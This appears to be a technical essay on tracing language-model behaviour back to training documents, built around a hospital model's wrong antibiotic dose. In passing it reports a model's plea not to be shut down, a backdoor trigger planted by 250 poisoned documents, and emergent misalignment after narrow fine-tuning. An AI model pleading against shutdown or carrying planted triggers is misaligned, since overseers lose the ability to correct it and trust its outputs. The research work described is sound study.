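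K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer separately. For each token, a layer's gradient is the product of its input and an error signal at its output. K-FAC therefore builds the layer's curvature from two small matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the error signals do. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a full curvature matrix of about 280 trillion entries, but the two small ones have 34 million in total. The approximation assumes that inputs and error signals vary independently and that layers do not interact. EK-FAC improves on K-FAC by measuring the curvature again along the main directions that the two matrices define. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to only some of each model's layers and could search only part of the training text.

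Random projection shrinks the gradients themselves. Multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix gives a much shorter list of numbers, and the dot products between these lists are close to the original ones. TrackStar combines this with two corrections:

$$G(d)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla\ell(d)}{\sqrt V}$$

V is the typical squared size of each weight's gradient, which many training programs already record. Dividing each gradient by the square root of V stops a few weights with large gradients from dominating. P is the random projection, which here reduces the gradient to 65,536 numbers. R approximates the curvature in this smaller space. TrackStar estimates R partly from the queries, which reduces the influence of whatever all the queries share, such as their wording. The final score is the dot product of the document's and the query's vectors after each is scaled to length one. This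 score can rank documents, but it no longer estimates the size of the change in log-probability.

### Following the training path

All these methods use a single set of weights, normally the final one. Path-based methods start from the step t at which the model trained on the document and follow its push through the rest of the run. For plain gradient descent over T steps, and apart from a constant for batch size, the score is

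$$I(d)\approx\eta_t\,g_q^{\top}\left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}\left(\mathbf{1}-\eta_sH_s\right)\right]g_d$$

where η<sub>s</sub> is the learning rate at step s, H<sub>s</sub> is the curvature there, and **1** is the identity matrix. Each factor in the product shows how one later step changes what remains of the document's push. With a single weight and a learning rate times curvature of 0.02, each step keeps 98% of the push, and 13% is left after 100 steps.

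MAGIC calculates a document's effect on a model's behaviour by working backwards through every training step. SOURCE uses less computation by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

Developers train most language models with AdamW, which adjusts each weight's step according to its recent gradients, so the formula for plain gradient descent doesn't describe their training accurately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and tested both on a small GPT-2 model during continued pre-training on Wikipedia text. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the correlation between the scores and the effects measured in re-runs was 0.84 with the AdamW version, up from 0.48 with the original. At ten times that learning rate, the AdamW version's correlation was 0.73.

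| Method | What the auditor needs besides the final weights and the corpus | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing | Curvature does not affect the ranking |
| TrackStar | Typical gradient sizes from training | The compressed gradients keep the important information |
| K-FAC and EK-FAC | A curvature estimate from a sample of documents | The weights are near a minimum |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | Little changes within a segment |
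| MAGIC and the AdamW version | A run that the auditor can replay step by step | A document's effect is small enough to treat as proportional to its push |

### Assumptions that continued pre-training strains

The influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum. The hospital's run makes one pass over the corpus and stops when the text runs out, so the documents' gradients may not sum to zero as they would at a minimum. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match leave-one-out effects poorly in neural networks. They interpret the scores more narrowly, as estimates of the effects of small changes around the trained weights, and expect them to miss large reorganisations of the model.

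A method that uses a single checkpoint also ignores the learning rate and the order of the documents. If the same document appears early in the run and again near the end, a method that uses only the final weights gives both copies the same score, because their gradients at those weights are identical. But Banaei and colleagues found that in OLMo 2, an early document had a larger initial effect, which then had more time to fade. A path-based method can account for both tendencies if the developer kept the necessary records.

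A document that taught the model something early in the run may have a low score at the end, because a document's gradient is small once the model predicts it well. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for very common facts.

The influence function also does not account for the starting point, because a minimum depends only on the data. But the model already gave "once" a probability of 0.10 before it trained on any clinical text. The auditor also has to choose which text to estimate the curvature from. Using only clinical documents leaves out the original training, but the original corpus may be unavailable. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) addresses the related case of a model that is pre-trained and then fine-tuned.

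Some document will always rank first, even if the real cause lies in the original training data and the auditor is searching only clinical documents. It therefore makes sense to trace only outputs that changed. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark that does this with "novel facts", which a model gets right only after further training on a set of texts. The hospital's auditor could likewise choose prompts on which the original and adapted models disagree.

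### What the calculation costs

The gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB per document at two bytes per parameter. Storing the gradients of all 10 million documents would take 160 petabytes, so the auditor has to compress them.

| Stored for each document | Numbers per document | Whole corpus at two bytes per number |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 8 billion | 160 PB |
| 64 × 64 numbers for each of 196 layers | 803,000 | 16 TB |
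| TrackStar's projection | 65,536 | 1.3 TB |
| A smaller projection | 4,096 | 82 GB |

The smallest version of the index would fit on a laptop but might lose too much detail. TrackStar's results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at 65,536 numbers per passage. Chang and colleagues stopped there because their index of 365 million passages had already reached 87 TB.

Even with compression, every document must still be run forwards and backwards through the model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, timed several attribution libraries, including their own, on four H200 chips. Using EK-FAC with projected gradients on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, their library scored 84 texts per second, each 512 tokens long. The hospital corpus contains about 19.5 million pieces of that length, so scoring all of it at that rate would take about 65 hours, or 260 chip-hours.

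In the same test, Bergson scored about 40 texts per second by gradient similarity, so scoring the whole corpus would take just under six days. With EK-FAC it scored only 0.5 per second, largely because it kept the curvature matrices at full size, and the corpus would take 15 months. These time estimates are probably too high, especially for Bergson, because each timed run covered only 512 texts and included one-off work on the curvature.

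An auditor who expects to ask many questions should store the compressed gradients. Each new question then needs one query gradient and a comparison with the stored gradients. Bergson can also score documents as it reads them, which avoids storage and compression, but a new set of questions requires another pass over the corpus.

Path-based methods need more memory. Liu and colleagues tested them on short continued pre-training runs on 512 texts of 128 tokens each. MAGIC and the full AdamW method each took about 20 minutes to process 64 queries about GPT-2, and both ran out of memory on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, even with a 183 GB chip. The AdamW method ran on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model in 73 seconds when it used only a random subset of the gradient entries.

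MAGIC can also handle larger models if the developer trains them with LoRA. Quirke and colleagues used it on a 7-billion-parameter model and 130 million tokens, and scored individual tokens for their effect on the model's knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. The hospital's run updated all the weights and used 77 times as much text. In Bergson's version of MAGIC, the number of saved training states grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 9,500 steps would need roughly 100 states. At four bytes per number, the weights and AdamW's two running averages take up 96 GB per state, so 100 states would take up nearly 10 TB.

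The auditor can rank documents without computing their gradients. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train one copy of the model towards a particular output and another away from it, then rank training texts by how much their loss differs between the copies. This takes two forward passes per document, or about two-thirds of the computation of a training pass, but the auditor has to repeat them for every output. The ranking uses the absolute difference, so it does not distinguish texts that encouraged the output from texts that discouraged it. The tests used GPT-2-sized models and at most 230 million tokens.

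### Matching the output's words

Text matching needs no gradients or model weights. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an answer with the full training data of Ai2's OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens. It uses the same kind of sorted index as infini-gram:

1. Starting at each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest stretch of text that also appears word for word in the training data, and discards stretches contained in longer ones.
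2. It scores the remaining stretches by multiplying together the frequencies of their tokens. It keeps those with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words.
3. For each one, it retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole prompt and answer.

This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of around 450 tokens. The tool's developers warn that a match does not show that a document caused the output. If the hospital's model writes "take one tablet once a day", thousands of documents about other drugs may contain the same words, and the tool would show ten of them.

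Small changes in wording can also hide the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many files shared, so for passages of more than about 15 tokens the true source often no longer ranked first. Software that replaces patients' names in clinical letters could cause the same problem. Text matching is therefore best for checking where a distinctive phrase occurs, and it can supply candidates for a slower method to score.

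### Scoring documents against a trait

A single output is a poor query when the auditor cares about a general habit, such as the model's tendency to prescribe antibiotics for colds, because the output's gradient also reflects its topic, length, abbreviations and layout.

Suppose each gradient has two numbers, the first for the prescribing habit and the second for the hospital's template wording. An answer written in template style has a query gradient of (1, 3). A template letter about physiotherapy pushes the model by (0, 3), and an informal note that prescribes antibiotics for a cold pushes it by (2, 0.5). If we measure gradient similarity with a dot product, the letter scores 9 and the note 3.5. If the query gradient includes only the habit, (1, 0), the letter scores 0 and the note 2.

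*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by representing a trait as a direction v in the model's activations. For the prescribing habit, an auditor could collect answers that recommend antibiotics and answers that advise rest, then subtract the average activations for the second group from those for the first. The method then uses the influence function with a new query, which measures how strongly the model's activations point along v. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had earlier traced concepts in image classifiers in a similar way.

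In one test, a model trained on harmful opinions gave violent advice about revenge, along with remarks on identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions attributed this output to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence attributed it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which were much closer to the harmful trait.

This problem may be smaller in larger models. When Grosse and colleagues traced an assistant's plea not to be shut down, the top-ranked texts for an 810-million-parameter model only shared phrases with the plea, while those for a 52-billion-parameter model shared its theme of wanting to survive. But the hospital's model is closer in size to the smaller one, and its corpus is full of standard phrases.

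Kowal and colleagues also simplified their formula until it no longer needed gradients of the weights. Projection Difference compares a training response with the response that the model would have given to the same prompt, and measures the difference along the trait direction:

$$s_{\text{PD}}(d)=v\cdot\left[a(d)-a(d')\right]$$

Here a(d) is the model's activation on the training example, and a(d′) is its activation on the model's own response. Vector Filter leaves out the a(d′) term and uses v·a(d).

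| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The last two times don't include estimating and inverting the curvature. At these speeds, scoring 10 million documents would take 6.6 days with Vector Filter and about 135 days with Concept Influence.

To test accuracy, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. Concept Influence reduced the unwanted trait more than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. Vector Filter did well when the training examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when the harmful trait came from mistakes in maths problems. Vector Filter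 also gave the best overall results on a real collection of assistant conversations. Training on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of them, and reduced a harmfulness score from about 2.3 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Vector Filter is the easiest to use on an unlabelled corpus because it needs only the text of each document. A terse clinical note can score highly for the prescribing habit even though it looks nothing like a chatbot's answer. But the method measures whether a document displays the trait more than whether training on it caused the behaviour, so a letter that the original model already predicted well could still score highly. Projection Difference corrects for this, but the original model would have to complete half of every letter for comparison, which would take considerably more compute.

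The wrong antibiotic dose is probably too specific to have a clear direction of its own. For errors like this, the auditor can word the same prescription in many ways and use Bergson to average the query gradients. Averaging keeps what the prompts have in common and reduces the effect of any one wording.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) derives a direction by comparing two models. After preference training, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model began to comply with harmful requests that also specified a format, such as a word limit. For 150 such requests, the researchers subtracted the activations for the refusals of the model before training from those for the trained model's answers, and averaged the differences. They then looked for preference pairs whose preferred and rejected responses differed in the same direction.

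Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 378,000 and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Scoring all the pairs took about 12 H100-hours, while a gradient-based method took 128 and a language model judge cost $500 in fees. Those two methods did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs. An auditor could build a direction from the hospital's original and adapted models in the same way, but clinical documents don't come in pairs.

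Other fast methods have a similar limitation. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents each example as a list of numbers that combines the activation at the end of the prompt with the gradient of the activation at the start of the response. The method scores a training example by how similar its list is to the unwanted output's list. On a mixture of harmless and harmful fine-tuning examples, at least 98% of the 100 top-scoring examples were harmful for each of three models. However, the method relies on a boundary between prompt and response, and plain text has no fixed one. Examples planted for one purpose also tend to resemble one another, so the result may partly reflect resemblance rather than causation.

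The best evidence from plain text concerns a more basic mechanism, induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) scored training texts by their estimated effect on the strength of this mechanism, then repeated part of the pre-training of models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Leaving out the highest-scoring texts, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the mechanism, while leaving out random texts had almost no effect. Many of the top texts were repetitive computer markup or meaningless repeated letters, which an auditor looking for the source of a useful ability would probably have dismissed as noise.

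## Testing whether the named documents are the real causes

Suppose an influence method ranks all 10 million hospital documents, and the auditor reports the top 1,000 as the cause of the wrong antibiotic dose. That conclusion has three premises:

1. A document's score tracks how much the model would change if the developer left that document out of training.
2. The effect of leaving out 1,000 documents is the sum of the effects of leaving out each one.
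3. The top-ranked documents have the property the auditor cares about, in this case a statement that patients take this antibiotic once a day.

If the scores predict the effects of removing documents, and those effects add up, training without the 1,000 documents should change the dose. The auditor also needs the third premise to explain why the dose changes and to know what to look for in the other documents. Researchers have tested all three premises, mostly on models much smaller than the hospital's.

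### Does the score track removal?

Training is partly random, so the effect of leaving out one document can vary between runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating how the data changes the distribution of outputs across runs. A document can affect how much the outputs vary without changing their average. For example, leaving out one document might keep the average probability of "once" at 0.60 but narrow the range across runs from 0.40–0.80 to 0.55–0.65.

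The scores also vary between training runs. *f-INE* (2025) reports that shuffling the training data alone made the scores from several common methods, including influence functions, inconsistent. If the auditor has repeat runs of the hospital's training, it makes sense to score the documents with each resulting model and distrust any document that ranks highly with only one of them.

Deng and colleagues avoid the shuffling problem by measuring a document's effect within one fixed run. After they adjusted the path-based scores for AdamW, nearly all the remaining error came from assuming that a document's effect is proportional to how much it changes the weights. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the document. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation between scores and measured effects fell from 0.67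 to 0.28 when the learning rate rose from 0.0000005 to 0.000006. The scores stayed accurate at much higher rates in GPT-2, so an auditor can't judge their accuracy from the learning rate alone.

In the hospital's run of 9,500 steps, scores for early documents would probably be the least reliable. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. The estimates correlated with the true errors at 0.83 to 0.89, so they could help an auditor decide which scores to ignore.

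### Do the effects add up?

To the usual sum of scores, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for overlap between documents. If leaving out group S would move the weights by δ<sub>S</sub>, they estimate the change in the loss f on some test text as

$$\Delta f\approx \nabla f\cdot\delta_S+\tfrac12\,\delta_S^{\top}H_f\,\delta_S$$

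The first term is the usual sum. The second is a correction that depends on H<sub>f</sub>, the curvature of the test loss. Suppose the model has two weights, and the test loss has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 2 for each. Leaving out letter A raises the first weight by 0.1, and leaving out its near-copy B does the same. The sum is 0.2 and the correction is 0.04, for a total of 0.24. If leaving out B raised the second weight by 0.1 instead, the correction would be 0.02. The usual method gives 0.2 in both cases.

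Heo and colleagues compared both estimates with actual retraining on six small problems, using groups of similar examples. The correction improved the rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67. But δ<sub>S</sub> is also a sum over documents, so the method may still fail on duplicates when either copy alone would have been enough.

Ignoring overlap can also lead to poor choices of training data. When Heo and colleagues chose instruction data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by individual scores, the model averaged 57.3 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random data. When they corrected for overlap, it averaged 66.9.

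### Do the top documents have the right property?

In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested influence methods by comparing two GPT-2-type models. They trained one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences in which their software found a chosen property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences should explain why the first model got those items right, so a good influence method should rank those sentences near the top.

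They tested four grammatical patterns on corpora of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They also tested facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each test item, they ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on an incorrect one. A hospital auditor could do the same with "once" and "twice". The table shows what share of the top ten sentences had the tested property, using the best of three influence methods on the largest corpora. It also shows how BM25 keyword search compared.

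| Property | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are" with words such as "few" | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC was the best influence method for grammar and TrackStar for facts, while plain gradient similarity was usually the weakest. Keyword search was perfect on reflexives, probably because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the word that marks the property.

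Many of the other top sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. About 22% had no finite verb; one example gave only a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that scaling all gradients to the same length gave these very short sentences too much weight.

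The low precision for facts may partly be due to the test. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts after filtering, but its accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, or about 103 facts, so it must have gained about 158 others. Some of the losses, like the gains, may have been unrelated to the missing sentences, and no method could have traced those losses correctly. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

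To save computation, Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of about 5 million sentences, which at 25 tokens each is only about 2% of the largest corpus. They then added all the sentences they had removed for a fact, making those sentences much more common than in the real corpus. This also makes the methods look better, and searching the whole corpus would probably give lower precision for facts.

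### How the corpus changes which method wins

Studies disagree about whether influence methods beat keyword search, partly because they use different corpora. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, changed one property of the corpus at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. For a fact taught by N documents, they measured recall as the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top N.

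With one document per fact, TRAK, an influence method that compresses gradients, had a recall of about 0.9. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test question reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. Keyword search did well throughout because each fact contained distinctive words. It would probably do worse in a hospital corpus, where thousands of letters share the same vocabulary.

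Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging over whole documents. A discharge letter may have 1,000 tokens, of which only one or two give the dose. Standard gradients also shrink in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the trained model gives the correct token. If the model has learned the dose and predicts it with probability 0.99, that token's gradient shrinks to 1% of its unscaled size, compared with 50% for a token predicted at 0.5.

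Removing this factor and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. A separate test measured how much accuracy the model lost when it was retrained without the top-ranked documents. For TRAK, removing the factor increased this loss from 8% to 40%. For EK-FAC, making both changes increased it from 30% to 46%. These gains are good evidence that the new rankings are closer to the real causes. But both tests traced facts with short answers, and an auditor would have to choose how many tokens to average without knowing the right answer.

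### Causes that do not have the property

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether sentences without a grammatical pattern can still help a model learn it. They studied 15 patterns in small models trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside every sentence their rules detected as containing it and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then retrained without those 60,000 and compared the result with that of removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

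Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every pattern and in all five trained models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The influential sentences were fairly specific to each pattern. Removing those for one pattern lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, but by only 0.3 points on others. For the five patterns with enough examples, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones.

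An auditor should therefore not dismiss a top-ranked document just because it doesn't mention the antibiotic. Deleting every letter with the wrong dose also might not correct the model. However, Dai and colleagues' models went through the data 40 times, and the largest losses were mostly on patterns the models had learned poorly, so the effects could be smaller in a single pass over a hospital corpus.

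### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to change the influential examples in an instruction dataset. They studied how often four models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters declined to answer unanswerable questions. For each model, they selected the 2.5% of examples with the highest or lowest influence scores. They then deleted them, doubled their weight or replaced their answers, and retrained the model with the data in the same order.

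Deleting and upweighting examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to what the scores predicted. Replacing the answers with refusals consistently made the models decline more often, and replacing them with direct answers made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples.

They also tested refusals of dangerous requests in one model. On one set of harmful prompts, the safety score was 0.792 after normal training and 0.784 after deleting the examples ranked as most helpful to refusal. Rewriting the answers in those examples as refusals raised the score to 0.880, while doing the same to random examples gave 0.795. When the new answers encouraged compliance instead, the score was 0.334 with the influential examples and 0.346 with random ones, so the choice of examples made little difference.

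Rewriting shows that certain examples are good places to teach a new behaviour, but not that their original text caused the old one, as the auditor claims. If the hospital corrected the dose in 1,000 letters and the retrained model gave the right advice, the corrected letters could have taught it the right dose even if other documents had caused the error.

### Training on the named documents

Researchers can also train another model on the named documents and see whether the behaviour appears. This tests whether the documents are sufficient to cause the behaviour, while removing them tests whether they were necessary. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested sufficiency in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour in unrelated areas that results from fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code or giving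 subtly bad medical advice.

Researchers produced emergent misalignment in four models by fine-tuning them on bad medical, legal or security advice. With sparse autoencoders, they looked for features more active in these models than in versions trained on good advice. They then strengthened candidate features in the versions trained on good advice to find which ones caused misaligned answers. Strengthening the feature with the largest effect, which was linked to requests for an "evil" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time.

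Next, they ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 of these features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of coercive control and sarcastic opinion pieces. To test the ranking, they fine-tuned a separate model on the top 1,000 documents for each feature. The targeted feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases.

The behaviour did not follow. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after training on 1,000 examples, all at the same learning rate.

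| Training examples | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked web documents, tidied up and given a prompt | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| New questions and answers that a model wrote from top-ranked documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| New questions and answers that a model wrote from random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

Training on the web documents also made 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent. The last row is a control for the possibility that the 10.4% came entirely from the way a language model writes questions and answers. The comparison suggests that the content of the top-ranked documents also contributed.

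Vetter and colleagues did not know whether any of these documents were in the models' original training data, so the ranking identifies a kind of text that might have shaped the features. Their negative result for human writing may not apply to continued pre-training, because they presented each document as an assistant's answer to a prompt. An auditor could follow the same steps with plain text by further training one copy of the original model on the top-ranked clinical documents and another on random documents from the same clinics, then comparing the two.

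### When the cause is spread across the corpus

Some behaviours have no short list of causes. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on all of Wikipedia got about 660 of the tested facts right. The model trained without any sentence the researchers could find that named both entities in a fact still got about 60% of those right. Some of those facts may have been easy to guess, and the software may have missed sentences that used unusual names, but other text clearly provided a good deal of support.

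Suppose that the hospital's model learned to write "once" from a million documents about other medicines, and that the effect grows with the logarithm of their number. Removing one document would undo less than a ten-millionth of the effect. Removing half a million would undo 5%, and removing 900,000 would undo 17%. The documents caused the behaviour together, but no single one was necessary. An influence method would still list a top ten, and the order of that list would depend largely on small differences in the documents' length or wording.

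In the opposite case, from Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents planted a trigger that appeared nowhere else in the data, so those documents were the whole cause. An auditor could tell the two cases apart by removing progressively more of the top-ranked documents, retraining each time, and comparing the results with those from removing equal numbers of random documents. If the behaviour drops sharply after a small removal, its cause is concentrated in a few documents.

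A cause can also look diffuse because the auditor is removing whole documents when the effect comes from particular tokens. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zachary Coalson and others on toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers then penalised the model during training for predicting the 2% of tokens most closely linked to toxicity. This cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency. Penalising a token is a stronger intervention than deleting it, so the size of the drop does not measure how much those tokens originally contributed.

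### Attributing behaviour to groups

When the causes of a behaviour are diffuse, an auditor can attribute it to groups of documents. Removing a large group can have a lasting effect. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, trained on data without documents about biological threats, still did noticeably worse on that subject after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers. Their developers knew which subject to remove, but the hospital's auditor would first have to decide what counts as a group.

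The simplest way to group documents is by information the owner already has, such as clinic, year or document type. *TiKMiX* (2025) scores whole domains of pre-training data by adding up their gradients, which takes much less computation than scoring every document. But if the cause is a writing habit shared by many clinics, grouping by clinic will split the relevant documents across groups. Clustering the text by meaning can find groups that nobody recorded, though documents on the same subject may have opposite effects on the model. For example, the letters with the right and wrong antibiotic doses would probably be in the same cluster.

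The auditor could instead group documents by their estimated effect on the model. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out that a group score near zero can mean either that no member has much effect or that large effects cancel out. For example, 1,500 letters might raise the log-probability of "once" by 0.2 in total while another 1,500 lower it by 0.2. Their method divides a group into clusters whose members would change the weights in similar ways, so it could separate the two sets of letters. They tested it on small classifiers and compared its estimates with an idealised model response, not with the results of retraining.

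Groups chosen by their scores should be tested on prompts that weren't used to calculate those scores, because a ranking can reflect quirks of the prompts behind it. Dai and colleagues used one set of test sentences to choose the influential text and another to measure the effect of removing it. The hospital's auditor should likewise keep some prescription prompts aside for testing. The auditor should also read each group to see whether its members share anything a doctor would recognise.

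Different groups of documents, like duplicate letters, can also teach the model the same behaviour. If notes about once-a-day medicines and a set of nursing schedules could each teach it to write "once", an auditor who removed one group at a time might wrongly conclude that neither had an effect. Removing both, or training the original model on each separately, would reveal their effect. Ten groups allow ten single removals and 45 pairs. At the earlier estimate of 1,900 chip-hours per run, the single removals alone would take 19,000 chip-hours before any repeats. Auditors can still use influence scores to choose which few combinations to test.

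### Judging attribution by its use

Matlin and colleagues argued in November 2026 that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about training data. An attribution ranking applies only to the run that produced it, but a property that explains the ranking can be tested on other corpora and turned into a rule for choosing data. They propose comparing such rules with methods that need fewer resources, such as quality classifiers, while giving each approach the same total resources and counting those used to discover the rule. They accept that their position fails if the rules don't do better. They ran no experiments.

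They also separate five questions that need different evidence. The table applies them to the hospital.

| Question | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents contributed to the wrong dose? | Influence scores for a stated output and a stated change to the data | Whether the same documents would matter in another run |
| What might explain their effect? | Reading them and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model really depended on that feature |
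| Does the explanation predict new results? | Predictions tested on results not used to form it | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Does changing the data help? | A controlled run that also checks for side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change would work elsewhere |
| How did the data change the model's workings? | A separately tested account linking the data, the model's internal activity and its behaviour | Which data to use next |

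I think their test is right for a developer who wants to repair the model, but too narrow for an audit. The hospital could fix the dose by adding thousands of correct prescriptions without learning what caused the error. A regulator investigating whether one clinic's records had harmed patients would still need to know what those records contributed to the original training run, even if that didn't help train the next model.
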